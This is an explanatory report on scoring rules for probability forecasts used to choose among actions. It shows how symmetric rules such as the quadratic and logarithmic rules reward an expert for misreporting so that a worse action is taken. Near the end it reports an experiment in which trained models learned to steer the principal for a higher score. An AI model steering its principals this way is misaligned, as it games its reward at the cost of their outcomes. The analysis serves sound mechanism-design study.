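# Scoring rules for probability forecasts when the principal takes the action with the highest forecast

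## The problem: many forecasts, one action tried

A scoring rule is a formula that sets a forecaster's pay based on the probability they reported and the outcome that followed. The two best-known rules date from around 1950 and are designed to make an honest probability the most profitable one to report. The classical theory deals with events that nobody involved can influence, such as tomorrow's rain. But many people buy forecasts to choose among several actions, and intend to take whichever one looks most likely to succeed. A forecaster paid under a rule that rewards honesty about the weather can then profit by lying.

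Suppose a firm has designed two marketing campaigns, A and B, and can afford to run only one. It asks an outside expert for the chance that each campaign, if run, would reach the firm's sales target by the end of the year. The expert reports 0.6 for A and 0.45 for B. The firm runs A, then pays the expert based on the 0.6 and whether sales reached the target. Nobody finds out what B would have done, so the firm can't check the 0.45 or the claim that A was the better choice.

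The firm in this story is the principal. It asks for the forecasts, chooses the action and pays. Its payment works properly for a single event, and starting with that case makes it easier to see what goes wrong in the firm's.

### Paying for one forecast

Let the expert report a probability p for some event. The principal pays f(p) if the event happens and g(p) if it does not, and the pair (f, g) is the scoring rule. An expert who privately believes the probability to be q, and who reports p, expects to earn

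q f(p) + (1 − q) g(p).

The rule is proper if p = q is a best report for every belief q, and strictly proper if it is always the only best report. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a principal who always pays $5. That rule is proper because no report beats the honest one, but it is not strictly proper and gives the expert no reason to be accurate.

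Rules that look sensible can fail even the weaker test. Suppose the principal pays p if the event happens and 1 − p if it does not. An expert who believes the event has probability q expects to earn qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), which is linear in p with slope 2q − 1. If q is 0.7, the slope is positive, so the expert does best by reporting 1, which earns 0.7 on average, compared with 0.58 for reporting truthfully.

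The quadratic rule repairs this by charging for the square of the error:

f(p) = 1 − (1 − p)², g(p) = 1 − p².

With belief q and report p, expected pay is 1 − q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p². Its derivative with respect to p is 2q(1 − p) − 2(1 − q)p, which simplifies to 2(q − p). Expected pay therefore rises as long as the report is below the belief and falls once the report is above it, so the honest report is the unique maximum and the rule is strictly proper. Multiplying out gives the same result in a form that shows the price of a lie:

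expected pay = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

Only the last term depends on the report. An expert who believes 0.7 expects 0.79 from saying so and 0.75 from saying 0.9.

The rule goes back to Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and worried about forecasters who studied the scoring system, rather than the weather, in order to game it. His version is a penalty that adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2. The rule above is one minus half of that penalty.

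The other standard choice is the logarithmic rule, which Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952:

f(p) = ln p, g(p) = ln(1 − p).

Here the derivative of expected pay is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), or (q − p)/(p(1 − p)), which again changes sign only at p = q. The payments are never positive, and an expert who reports 0 for an event that then happens owes an infinite amount, so a principal who used this rule would add a constant and forbid reports at the extremes. For a single event, the principal can multiply both payments by the same positive number and add a fixed sum to f, to g or to both without changing the best report, because the expected value of those sums does not depend on p.

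### What an honest expert expects to earn

Much of the analysis of payment rules for decisions runs through one function, the honest expected score:

T(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p).

It gives the average pay of an expert who believes p and reports p. For the two standard rules it works out as follows.

| | Quadratic | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| f(p) | 1 − (1 − p)² | ln p |
| g(p) | 1 − p² | ln(1 − p) |
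| T(p) | 1 − p + p² | p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) |
| T′(p) | 2p − 1 | ln(p/(1 − p)) |
| T(0.5) | 0.75 | −0.693 |
| T(0.9) | 0.91 | −0.325 |

Both functions are U-shaped, with their lowest point at one half. Other rules can have their lowest point elsewhere, but T is strictly convex for every strictly proper rule, meaning that the curve lies below any chord between two of its points.

The reason is geometric. For a fixed report p, expected pay, q f(p) + (1 − q) g(p), is a straight line in the true probability q, with slope f(p) − g(p). Under a strictly proper rule, this line meets T at q = p, where the report is honest, and lies strictly below T everywhere else. If p is strictly between two probabilities a and b, the line is below T at both a and b, so the chord from T(a) to T(b) lies above the line over the whole interval. At p, where the line meets T, the chord is therefore above T(p).

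The same picture gives the slope of T. A line that touches a smooth curve at one point and stays below it elsewhere is the tangent there, so

T′(p) = f(p) − g(p).

We can confirm this by differentiating T, which gives f(p) − g(p) + p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p). The last two terms sum to zero by the first-order condition for honesty. The slope of T is therefore f(p) − g(p), which is how much more the expert gets if the event happens than if it does not. Under the quadratic rule, an expert who reports 0.7 gets 0.91 if the event happens and 0.51 if it does not. The difference is 0.4, which equals T′(0.7).

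One can also run the argument backwards. Gneiting and Raftery prove that every strictly proper rule, apart from some technical conditions at the end points, comes from a strictly convex function T through

f(p) = T(p) + (1 − p) T′(p), g(p) = T(p) − p T′(p).

Designing a rule therefore means drawing a convex curve and reading the payments off its tangents. Gneiting and Raftery also note that f always rises with the report and g always falls.

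Convexity is useful because it rewards experts for gathering information. If an expert starts at 0.5 and does research that will move the belief to 0.1 or 0.9 with equal chances, expected pay under the quadratic rule rises from 0.75 to 0.91. In Brier's own example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. Repeating 0.3 every day would have incurred a penalty of 0.42, while the actual forecasts, which separated the wet days from the dry ones fairly well, incurred 0.19. On the scale used here, those penalties correspond to pay of 0.79 and about 0.905 a day.

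The same curve also means that the expert expects to earn more from forecasting a near-certainty than a toss-up, however much the expert knows about either. This is harmless as long as somebody else picks the event.

### Umbrellas and campaigns

Acting on a forecast does not by itself spoil a scoring rule. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast two people who are interested in rain. One faces a drought and wonders whether to invest in a rain dance; the other sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella. The first needs to know whether the action changes the weather. The second needs only the chance of rain. If π is the payoff, X the action and Y the weather, the effect of the action splits into two parts:

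dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X).

Evaluating the first part requires predicting Y. The second part depends on the causal effect of X on Y, and it is zero for umbrellas because ∂Y/∂X = 0.

A strictly proper rule stays strictly proper in the umbrella case. The principal will see whether it rained whether or not they took an umbrella, and the expert's belief q is the same either way, so the expression for expected pay is the same as above. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who must hold a ceremony in the park or in a rented banquet hall, and picks the park if the forecast chance of rain is below some threshold. The forecast determines the venue, but it can be checked against the weather at either one.

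In this setting the principal's own payoff can serve as the scoring rule. Wang and Yu (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, consider a traveller who values a ride at 4 in any weather, and a walk at 10 if it is clear and 2 if it snows. Walking is worth 10 − 8p on average, where p is the chance of snow, so the traveller walks if the reported chance is below 3/4. If the forecaster is paid whatever the traveller gets, an honest report maximises the forecaster's expected score, because it leads the traveller to the better choice. The honest expected score is the larger of 4 and 10 − 8p. That function is convex but has straight stretches, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. For example, a forecaster who believes the chance of snow is 0.2 has the same expected score after reporting 0.6. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, observe that every such decision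 under uncertainty generates a proper scoring rule.

The two campaigns are different. The expert now holds two beliefs, q_A and q_B, and submits two reports, p_A and p_B. If the firm applies a scoring rule to whichever campaign it runs, the expert expects

- q_A f(p_A) + (1 − q_A) g(p_A) if p_A is the higher report,
- q_B f(p_B) + (1 − q_B) g(p_B) if p_B is the higher report.

Strict properness ensures that, within each line, the expert does best by reporting truthfully on the action the firm runs. It does not determine which line is larger, and the expert picks the line by choosing which action gets the higher report. Since T differs from one probability to another, the expert can have a reason to steer, that is, to misreport so that the firm takes the action that pays the expert best.

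This can happen only when the firm uses the report to choose a campaign and never sees the outcome of the other one. If the firm had settled on campaign A before reading the report, only the first line would apply, and the expert would be honest about A. If it had run both campaigns, in separate regions, and paid a score for each, the expert would earn the sum of two strictly proper scores and would be honest about both.

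The action need not influence the outcome, as a rain dance is meant to, for this problem to arise. When an oil company has one rig and two plots of land, drilling doesn't change where the oil is, but the company learns only about the plot it drills. An expert who forecasts both plots is therefore in the same position as the one who forecasts both campaigns. Boutilier makes the same distinction: in the mayor's problem one random event matters for every decision, whereas in the harder problem each decision depends on its own random variable, which the principal observes only after taking that decision.

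This problem arises wherever people sell advice. Chen and colleagues describe a company that must invest in either solar or wind power. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) describes the same failure with language models as paid advisers. The principal follows the advice and sees only the outcome of the chosen action, so the advice changes what the principal can observe.

### The decision rule and the standing assumptions

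Boutilier credits the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm with the first explicit formal treatment of a principal who uses an expert's forecasts to make decisions. They call the firm's policy the max decision rule. The principal takes the action with the highest reported probability of success and breaks ties in some way fixed beforehand. The rule suits a principal who cares only about success when the actions all cost the same.

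The problem is also hard to avoid. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, describe a firm that can sign a binding contract about the expert's pay but cannot, or does not want to, promise to choose its actions partly at random. Once the firm has the report, the only evidence it has favors the action with the highest forecast. The contract can make pay depend on the report and on what happened after the decision, but not on what would have happened after a different one.

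Unless stated otherwise, the expert maximises expected pay. This rules out risk aversion, which can give an expert reason to misreport under a proper rule even when there is only one event to forecast. Suppose the quadratic rule pays $1,000 per unit of score. An expert who believes the probability is 0.7 and reports it receives $910 if the event happens and $510 if it doesn't, which is $790 on average. Reporting 0.5 brings $750 for certain, and a risk-averse expert may well prefer that. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) studies which rules keep such an expert honest. Maximising expected pay also rules out any private interest in the decision, such as that of the weather forecaster Boutilier imagines, who is related to the owner of the banquet hall. The expert also already holds the relevant beliefs and need not spend money or effort to form them.

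The expert knows both the scoring rule and the decision rule before reporting, as Chen and colleagues also assume, and the principal commits to following both. Without this commitment, a principal who suspected steering could discount the report and act on a corrected version, but the expert would foresee the correction and adjust the report to it. Boutilier points out that the two would then be playing a game, which would generally leave the principal unsure what the expert believed.

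## How much honesty can be asked for

Ideally, the firm would find a payment under which the expert does better by reporting both true probabilities than by making any other report. This would extend strict properness from one forecast to several. Othman and Sandholm (2010), in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, proved that no such payment exists if the principal uses a deterministic decision rule, meaning one where the report fixes the choice with no randomness. The max decision rule is deterministic.

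### Why strict properness is out of reach

The proof compares two experts who agree about the action the firm will take and disagree about the other one. Suppose Ann believes that campaign A would succeed with probability 0.6 and campaign B with probability 0.45, while Bob believes the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3. An honest report from either expert leads the firm to run A. The payment may depend in any way on the full report, the action and the outcome. Let W(0.6, 0.45) be the average pay from reporting Ann's numbers when A succeeds with probability 0.6, and let W(0.6, 0.3) be the average pay from reporting Bob's under the same condition.

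Ann and Bob agree on both averages. Each report leads to A, and they hold the same belief about A. Strict properness would then require

- W(0.6, 0.45) > W(0.6, 0.3), since otherwise Ann would do at least as well by submitting Bob's numbers,
- W(0.6, 0.3) > W(0.6, 0.45), since otherwise Bob would do at least as well by submitting Ann's.

These cannot both hold, so no payment is strictly proper. Larger stakes or a cleverer formula would not help, because the firm will never observe anything relevant to the disagreement about B.

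The argument relies on two beliefs that lead to the same action and give it the same forecast, but differ in their forecasts for other actions. Such pairs are easy to find under the max rule, and they exist under every other deterministic rule too. With two actions, A and B, let each forecast be 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, which makes nine possible reports. If there were no such pair, each of the three forecasts for A could appear in at most one report that leads to A, and likewise for B. Then at most six reports could lead to A or B, but all nine must. With n actions, the same reasoning allows at most 3n of the 3ⁿ possible reports to lead to an action.

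Adding a little randomness to the choice does not solve the firm's problem either. In *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, Chen and Kash (2011) extend the result to any decision rule under which two such beliefs produce the same odds of each action and leave some action with no chance. Suppose the firm has three campaigns and tosses a coin between the two with the highest forecasts. An expert who believes 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 and one who believes 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 are then in the same position as Ann and Bob. Strict properness is possible again if the principal gives every action a positive chance, but this requires sometimes taking an action with a lower forecast. The impossibility result applies to a single expert. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proves that a principal with two or more forecasters in zero-sum competition can choose deterministically and still have strict properness.

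### The weaker standard

Othman and Sandholm therefore settled for a weaker guarantee, which they called quasi-strict properness. A payment is quasi-strictly proper if an honest report is a best report and every best report is honest about the action taken, though perhaps not about the other actions.

A flat fee satisfies only the first half of the definition, and the quadratic rule satisfies only the second. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) considers two actions that succeed with probabilities 0.5 and 0.25, and a principal who follows the max rule. Under the quadratic rule, an expert who reports both probabilities honestly expects a score of 0.75. If the expert instead reports less than 0.25 for the better action and an honest 0.25 for the worse one, the principal takes the worse action and the expert expects a score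 of 0.8125.

Othman and Sandholm's own wording of the definition did not allow for ties, and Chen and Kash amended it. The payment that Othman and Sandholm proposed for the max rule is the quadratic rule with 1 taken off the payment for failure:

f(p) = 2p − p², g(p) = −p².

Under this payment, an honest expert's expected score is T(p) = p². Suppose the expert believes that actions A and B each succeed with probability 0.5, and that the principal breaks ties in favor of A. If the expert reports honestly, the principal takes A and the expert's expected score is 0.25. If the expert instead reports 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, the principal takes B and the expert's expected score is still 0.25. The payment therefore fails the original definition, because the expert can misstate the probability for A, the action the principal would have taken under honest reporting, without lowering the expected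 score. The misreport does no harm, though, because B is just as good as A and the expert reported B's probability honestly.

Chen and Kash's version requires a report to earn strictly less than an honest one if it misstates the probability of any action the principal might take after reading it. A report of 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B may earn as much as an honest one, because the principal takes B and the forecast for B is true. If the principal chooses at random, the requirement applies to every action with a positive chance of being chosen.

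According to Chen and colleagues, the max rule gives the principal the action that the expert thinks most likely to succeed and an accurate forecast for that action. The definition guarantees only the accurate forecast. That the principal also gets the expert's preferred action follows from how the max rule switches between actions, as derived at the end of this section.

The principal has no assurance that the forecasts for the other actions are honest. Suppose the expert believes that three campaigns would succeed with probabilities 0.6, 0.45 and 0.3. Reporting 0.6, 0.1 and 0.59 earns the expert exactly as much as reporting the truth. The firm still runs the right campaign, can plan around a true 0.6, and learns that the expert puts neither alternative above 0.6. But if the agency behind the first campaign went out of business, the firm would turn to the third, which is the worst of the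 three. The firm also couldn't work out how much more likely an expensive campaign was to succeed than a cheap one.

The expert has no reason to lie about the untaken actions, and many people would tell the truth when they have nothing to lose by it. But the payment also gives the expert no reason to forecast those actions carefully, and a small favor from someone who sells the third campaign could be enough to make the expert lie. A principal who needs only the decision doesn't have to ask for these forecasts. Chen and colleagues analyse a version in which the expert recommends an action and forecasts its result, and the principal follows the recommendation.

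### Why untaken forecasts cannot affect pay

A firm might hope to recover some of the lost information by letting the expert's pay depend on the forecast for B. Ann and Bob show why it can't. Under a quasi-strictly proper payment, honesty must still be a best report for each of them, so both of the earlier inequalities hold with ≥ in place of >. They are compatible only if

W(0.6, 0.45) = W(0.6, 0.3).

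An expert who gives A a probability of 0.6 must therefore expect the same pay whatever they report for B, as long as the firm still runs A. A firm that likes decisive advice might add a bonus of one tenth of the gap between the two forecasts. Every expert who wanted the firm to run A would then report 0 for B.

Equal averages leave one loophole, because the forecast for B might change the payments for success and failure in ways that cancel out. Suppose the firm pays the quadratic score for A, but when the report is 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, it adds 0.2 after a success and subtracts 0.3 after a failure. If A's true probability of success is 0.6, the expected adjustment is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.

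An expert who believes 0.61 for A and 0.45 for B earns 0.7621 on average by reporting honestly. Reporting 0.6 for A lowers that average by 0.01², or 0.0001. Reporting 0.3 for B as well brings in the adjustment, which adds 0.122 − 0.117 = 0.005, so the expert earns 0.7670 on average by lying. Making the adjustment smaller does not remove the problem. The loss from a small misstatement is proportional to its square, while the gain from the adjustment is proportional to the misstatement itself, so the gain is larger whenever the expert's belief for A is above 0.6 but close enough to it. The two payments must therefore be the same whatever the report gives for B, at least wherever T is smooth. At a corner of T, more than one pair of payments can give the same average, so the payments could vary there without affecting what an honest expert expects.

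Chen and Kash call this an independence of irrelevant alternatives condition, and note that Othman and Sandholm had already found it for deterministic rules. The condition greatly simplifies the design problem, because the firm needs only a payment f_A(p_A) or g_A(p_A) if it runs A, and f_B(p_B) or g_B(p_B) if it runs B. The formulas may differ between actions, and each action has its own honest expected score, T_A or T_B.

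### Where the decision can switch

Quasi-strict properness also limits which decision rules a principal can use. This limit comes from the beliefs at which a tiny change in an honest report can move the principal from A to B. Under the max rule, these are the beliefs with equal probabilities for the two actions.

At any such belief, say a for A and b for B, the expert must expect equal pay from both actions:

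T_A(a) = T_B(b).

Suppose instead that A were worth 0.3 to the expert there and B only 0.2. An expert whose true belief lay just on B's side of the line could report a forecast just on A's side. The small error would lose the expert almost nothing, and the switch to A would gain nearly 0.1.

Convexity gives a shorter proof. As with a single forecast, expected pay for a fixed report is linear in the expert's beliefs. Honest pay is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex and has no jumps in the interior of its domain. Since honest pay equals T_A on one side of the switch and T_B on the other, T_A and T_B must be equal at the switch. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) applies this approach to a wide class of truthful payments and points out that many of the results on decision rules follow from it.

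Suppose next that the payments are continuous, in the sense that a tiny change in the report never produces a jump in the pay for a success or for a failure. At the switch, the expert then receives the same f for a success and the same g for a failure on either side. Equal expected pay becomes

a f + (1 − a) g = b f + (1 − b) g,

which rearranges to (a − b)(f − g) = 0. Either the two probabilities are equal, or f = g and the expert's pay ignores the outcome. Since f − g is the slope of a strictly convex curve, it can be zero at only one probability for each action. That exception covers a single point at most, not a whole line of switching beliefs. This is Othman and Sandholm's boundary result: with a continuous scoring rule, the decision can switch only where the probabilities are equal.

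Continuity is essential here. Chen and Kash construct a quasi-strictly proper payment for a principal who takes the action whose probability of success is farthest from 0.5. The expected payment is T(p) = (p − 0.5)², where p is that action's probability. Actions with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 tie, and the expert expects 0.04 from either. But the payment for a success is discontinuous where the decision switches between them, jumping between −0.24 and 0.16.

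A more natural rule that violates the condition is "prefer A unless B is 10 points better", which would suit a firm if A were the cheaper campaign. The decision switches when the forecasts for A and B are 0.5 and 0.6, and also when they are 0.6 and 0.7. If the firm uses one payment formula for both campaigns, equal pay at these points requires T(0.5) = T(0.6) = T(0.7), but a strictly convex curve cannot take the same value at three points.

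Suppose the firm uses this rule with Othman and Sandholm's payment, and the expert believes 0.5 for A and 0.58 for B. An honest report leads to A and earns the expert 0.5² = 0.25 on average. If the expert lowers the forecast for A to 0.4, the gap widens to 18 points, the firm runs B, and the expert expects 0.58² = 0.3364. The firm has then bought the expensive campaign for a gain of 8 points, which is less than the gain it had decided would justify the expense. Payments that jump at the point where the firm switches from A to B can support a margin like this one.

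The max rule meets the condition because it switches only at equal probabilities. If the firm pays the same f and g for every action, pay is therefore equal at the switch. Conversely, the max rule can switch at any shared probability p, so T_A(p) must equal T_B(p) for every p. The two curves then have the same slopes and hence the same payments, so a firm that follows the max rule with a quasi-strictly proper payment has to use one formula for all its actions.

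With a single curve T, if honesty is a best report, the expert also loses expected pay by steering the principal to a worse action. An expert who believes 0.6 for A and 0.45 for B can get B run by reporting 0.45 for B and something lower for A, and would then expect to be paid T(0.45). Honesty is a best report only if T(0.6) is at least as large. The same comparison applies to every pair of probabilities, so T can never fall as p rises. T is also strictly convex, so it has no flat stretch and must rise all the way from 0 to 1. Under Othman and Sandholm's payment, getting B run instead of A would lower the expert's expected pay from 0.36 to 0.2025.

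## Testing a payment rule: why symmetric rules fail

A firm that follows the max rule can test any strictly proper scoring rule by plotting T, the expected score for an honest forecast, against p. The scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper if the curve rises all the way from p = 0 to p = 1. If the curve falls anywhere, some expert will profit by steering.

### The test and its proof

Suppose first that T rises throughout. An expert holds beliefs q₁, …, qₙ about n actions, and the highest of them is q*. Whatever the expert reports, the principal takes some action i on the strength of a report pᵢ, and the expert expects

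qᵢ f(pᵢ) + (1 − qᵢ) g(pᵢ) ≤ T(qᵢ) ≤ T(q*).

The first inequality holds because the rule is strictly proper for a single event, with equality only if pᵢ = qᵢ. The second holds because T is increasing, with equality only if qᵢ = q*. An honest report earns T(q*), so no report earns more. Any report that earns as much must lead the principal to an action with the highest true probability and state that probability truthfully.

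Now suppose that T does not rise throughout. Because T is strictly convex, it must then fall somewhere, so some expert expects more pay from the worse of two actions. That expert can get the worse action taken by giving the better one a lower forecast. The lie carries no risk, because nobody will find out what the better action would have done. The expert also loses no pay for inaccuracy, because the forecast for the action taken is honest.

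The only remaining problem arises when the worse action is certain to fail, because an expert cannot report less than 0. But T is convex, so if it falls anywhere, it starts falling at 0. It therefore also falls between two probabilities just above 0, and the argument works for those.

Chen and colleagues prove a more general version for an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its result. Whenever the principal strictly prefers one result to another, an honest expert's expected score must be higher for the preferred one. To prove this, they suppose that the worse result pays at least as well as the better one, and consider an expert who thinks that one action leads to the worse result and every other action leads to the better one. That expert loses nothing by recommending the worse action, and their definition counts even that as a failure.

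With two outcomes, the firm does not even have to draw the curve. The slope of T is f(p) − g(p), and convexity makes it smallest at p = 0. As long as the payments do not jump there, T rises throughout exactly when

f(0) ≥ g(0).

The quadratic rule has f(0) = 0 and g(0) = 1, so it fails the test. Othman and Sandholm's payment, 2p − p² for a success and −p² for a failure, has f(0) = g(0) = 0, so it passes. Since f rises with the report and g falls, any rule that passes the test pays more for a success than for a failure at every report above 0. Under the quadratic rule, however, an expert who has reported 0.3 gets 0.51 if the campaign succeeds and 0.91 if it fails, and so has a financial interest in its failure.

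### A worked example

Othman and Sandholm's own example uses the logarithmic rule. Action A succeeds with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.25. If the expert reports both honestly, the principal takes A and the expert expects

0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693.

If the expert reports 0.2 for A, the lie used when *Joint Scoring Rules* retells the example, and an honest 0.25 for B, the principal takes B and the expert expects

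0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562.

The expert gains 0.131, and the principal's chance of success halves. Othman and Sandholm give the two scores as about 0.70 and 0.756, which match a rule that pays 1 plus the base-10 logarithm. Neither the change of base nor the added 1 affects which report is best.

Under the quadratic rule, the same lie raises the expert's expected pay from 0.75 to 0.8125. Expected pay is 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)², where q(1 − q) is the variance of the outcome. When somebody else picks the event, the expert can only reduce the last term. Here the expert can also change q by changing the action. The gain comes from the variance, which falls from 0.25 to 0.1875 when the lie makes the principal take B instead of A.

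The expert is therefore choosing the easier forecasting problem. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* illustrates this with traffic. If jams on Route A are hard to predict, a forecaster can announce a terrible one there, so that all drivers take Route B, where traffic is easier to predict. The forecaster then earns a good score for Route B and is never scored on the false alarm about Route A.

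The expert is penalized for overstating the worse action, B, but not for understating the better one, A. The expert could get B taken by reporting 0.51 for it and an honest 0.5 for A. The principal would then score the 0.51 against an action that succeeds only a quarter of the time. Expected pay would be 0.745 under the quadratic rule and −0.703 under the logarithmic rule, slightly less than honesty earns in each case.

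This also makes steering hard to detect from the expert's record. If the firm faced this choice a hundred times, the actions it took would succeed about 25 times, matching the expert's 25% forecasts. Those forecasts would look accurate, and the firm would never see the outcomes that could expose the false ones.

### Every symmetric rule fails

The logarithmic and quadratic rules share a property that guarantees this failure. A scoring rule is symmetric if f(1 − p) = g(p), so that a report of 0.8 followed by a success earns the same as a report of 0.2 followed by a failure. Replacing p with 1 − p also gives g(1 − p) = f(p). It follows that

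T(1 − p) = (1 − p) f(1 − p) + p g(1 − p) = (1 − p) g(p) + p f(p) = T(p).

The curve therefore has the same height at 0.1 as at 0.9, so it cannot rise throughout. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric rule is quasi-strictly proper with the max decision rule. Larger stakes do not help, because they also multiply the gain from steering. Adding the same fee to both payments does not help either, because it raises the whole curve without changing its shape. A fixed bonus paid only for success does change the shape, and a large enough bonus can fix the quadratic rule.

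Suppose a rival wanted the firm's campaign to fail and could choose which campaign to run. The rival could offer the expert the same symmetric contract and run the campaign with the lowest reported probability of success. Because the contract treats success and failure alike, the expert would want the same campaign run in both cases. That campaign cannot be the best choice for both the firm and the rival unless all the campaigns are equally likely to succeed.

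The result covers most of the rules a principal is likely to find in a textbook. Winkler (1994), in *Evaluating Probabilities*, observed that the rules in the literature and in use were invariably symmetric, and proposed asymmetric ones as better measures of forecasting skill. *Joint Scoring Rules* favors symmetry on the ground that the principal then does not have to specify preferences over all the outcomes. Specifying them can be hard when there are many outcomes, but it is easy for a firm that either meets its sales target or misses it.

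### Which action the expert picks

Under any strictly proper symmetric rule, the expert's expected payment for an honest report is a strictly convex function of the true probability, lowest at one half and rising equally on either side. The expert therefore wants the principal to take the action whose probability of success is farthest from one half. To get it chosen, the expert reports its true probability and gives every other action a lower one. If its true probability is 0, no report can be lower, but the expert can report a number slightly above 0 for it and lose almost nothing.

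With two actions, let A be the better one. The expert gains from steering if B is farther from one half than A is. Under the quadratic rule, T(p) = 0.75 + (p − 0.5)², so the gain is

T(q_B) − T(q_A) = (q_A − q_B)(1 − q_A − q_B).

The first factor is positive, so the forecaster gains from steering exactly when the two probabilities sum to less than 1. The size of the gain differs between symmetric rules, but this condition is the same for all of them.

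| Beliefs for A and B | Sum | Quadratic score if A is taken | Quadratic score if B is taken | Expert's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.45 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.7525 | A |
| 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.79 | B |
| 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.8125 | B |
| 0.9 and 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.9525 | B |

The first two rows show the beliefs of Ann and Bob, who agreed about campaign A. Ann does best by giving honest advice. Bob thinks less of campaign B than she does, and for that reason gets the firm to run it. In the last row, the expert persuades the firm to run a campaign that would almost certainly fail instead of one that would almost certainly succeed. At $1,000 per unit of score, the expert would do this to gain $42.50.

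With more than two actions, the action whose probability is farthest from one half is always either the best or the worst, since every other probability lies between those two. The expert therefore steers the principal to either the best action or the worst, and to the worst whenever the highest and lowest probabilities sum to less than 1.

The quadratic rule keeps an expert honest if the principal picks the action whose forecast is farthest from 0.5, which is the action with the most predictable result, good or bad. The payment rule that Chen and Kash built for this principal is the quadratic rule with 0.75 subtracted from both payments. A firm that wants to meet its sales target would instead pick the action most likely to meet it.

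### What steering costs the principal

The principal's loss depends on which probabilities are common. The following calculation is original to this report. Suppose there are n actions whose probabilities of success are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Only the expert knows these probabilities.

If the advice is honest, the principal takes the action with the highest probability. The chance that all n probabilities are below x is xⁿ, so the highest probability has density nxⁿ⁻¹ and average n/(n + 1).

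We can find the average under steering by replacing every probability q with 1 − q. The new set of probabilities is as likely as the old one, and each action's probability is as far from one half as before, so the expert steers to the same action. But that action's probability is now 1 − q instead of q. The average probability of the chosen action therefore equals 1 minus itself, so it is one half. The principal would do as well by choosing an action at random and not paying an expert.

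| Number of actions | Chance of success, honest advice | Chance of success, steering | Expert's quadratic score, honest advice | Expert's quadratic score, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.5 | 0.850 | 0.900 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.5 | 0.924 | 0.958 |

Honest advice becomes more valuable as the number of actions grows, but steered advice does not. When the expert steers among ten actions, the principal takes the best one about half the time and the worst one otherwise. The chosen action succeeds with probability 0.95 on average in the first case and 0.05 in the second. The expert gains only 0.034 by steering, while the principal's chance of success falls by 0.41.

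The uniform assumption favors symmetric rules because it makes likely successes as common as likely failures. Suppose instead that each action's probability of success is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5. The worst action is now always the farthest from one half, so the expert always steers the principal to it. With two actions, the average chance of success is 1/3 under honest advice, 1/4 under random choice and 1/6 under steering. With ten, it is 0.455 under honest advice and 0.045 under steering. A company that used the quadratic rule to choose among risky drilling sites could do much worse than one that chose at random.

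These figures assume that the expert finds the most profitable report. *Joint Scoring Rules* tested whether a trained model would find it, in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. The simulated principal chose at random, but favored actions that the forecasts made look better. The models learned from their logarithmic score. Without a safeguard against steering, their forecasts for the chosen actions became very accurate, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The principal's results stopped improving at about the same time. A model with a poor forecast for some action could improve its score by steering the principal away from that action, and training then did little to correct the forecast. The experiment is evidence that a model can learn to steer when steering raises its score. It gives little indication of how often this would happen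 in ordinary training, because the training here deliberately rewarded the models for influencing the choice.

### When symmetric rules do no harm

A symmetric rule is safe if the principal knows that every action has at least even odds of success. T rises as the probability goes from one half to 1, and the proof that a rising T suffices compares T only at the expert's true beliefs, which all lie in that range. An expert with these beliefs has no reason to report a probability below one half for the action taken, so the principal doesn't have to forbid such reports. For example, a hospital choosing between two routine operations that both nearly always succeed could pay for forecasts with the quadratic rule.

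A weaker condition is enough. The expert has no reason to steer if the highest and lowest probabilities sum to more than 1. For example, the principal may know that one established option works at least 80% of the time and that no alternative works less than 25% of the time. The principal must know this from a source other than the expert's report, since an expert who is steering will report whatever numbers are needed.

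The firm could also try to create the safe case by lowering its sales target until each campaign was certain to have at least a 50% chance of reaching it. The quadratic rule would then elicit honest forecasts for the lower target. But the campaign most likely to reach the lower target may not be the one most likely to reach the original, so the firm could still run the wrong campaign.

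## Winkler's asymmetric rules under the same test

Under a symmetric rule, an honest expert's expected score is lowest when the chance of success is one half. In *Evaluating Probabilities*, Winkler moved this low point to a baseline probability c, such as the local frequency of rain. If c is below one half, the honest expected score rises over a longer range than under a symmetric rule, but it still falls between 0 and c, so the change isn't enough to keep a firm's expert honest. The choice of baseline does affect how often an expert gains from steering.

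### Measuring skill against a baseline

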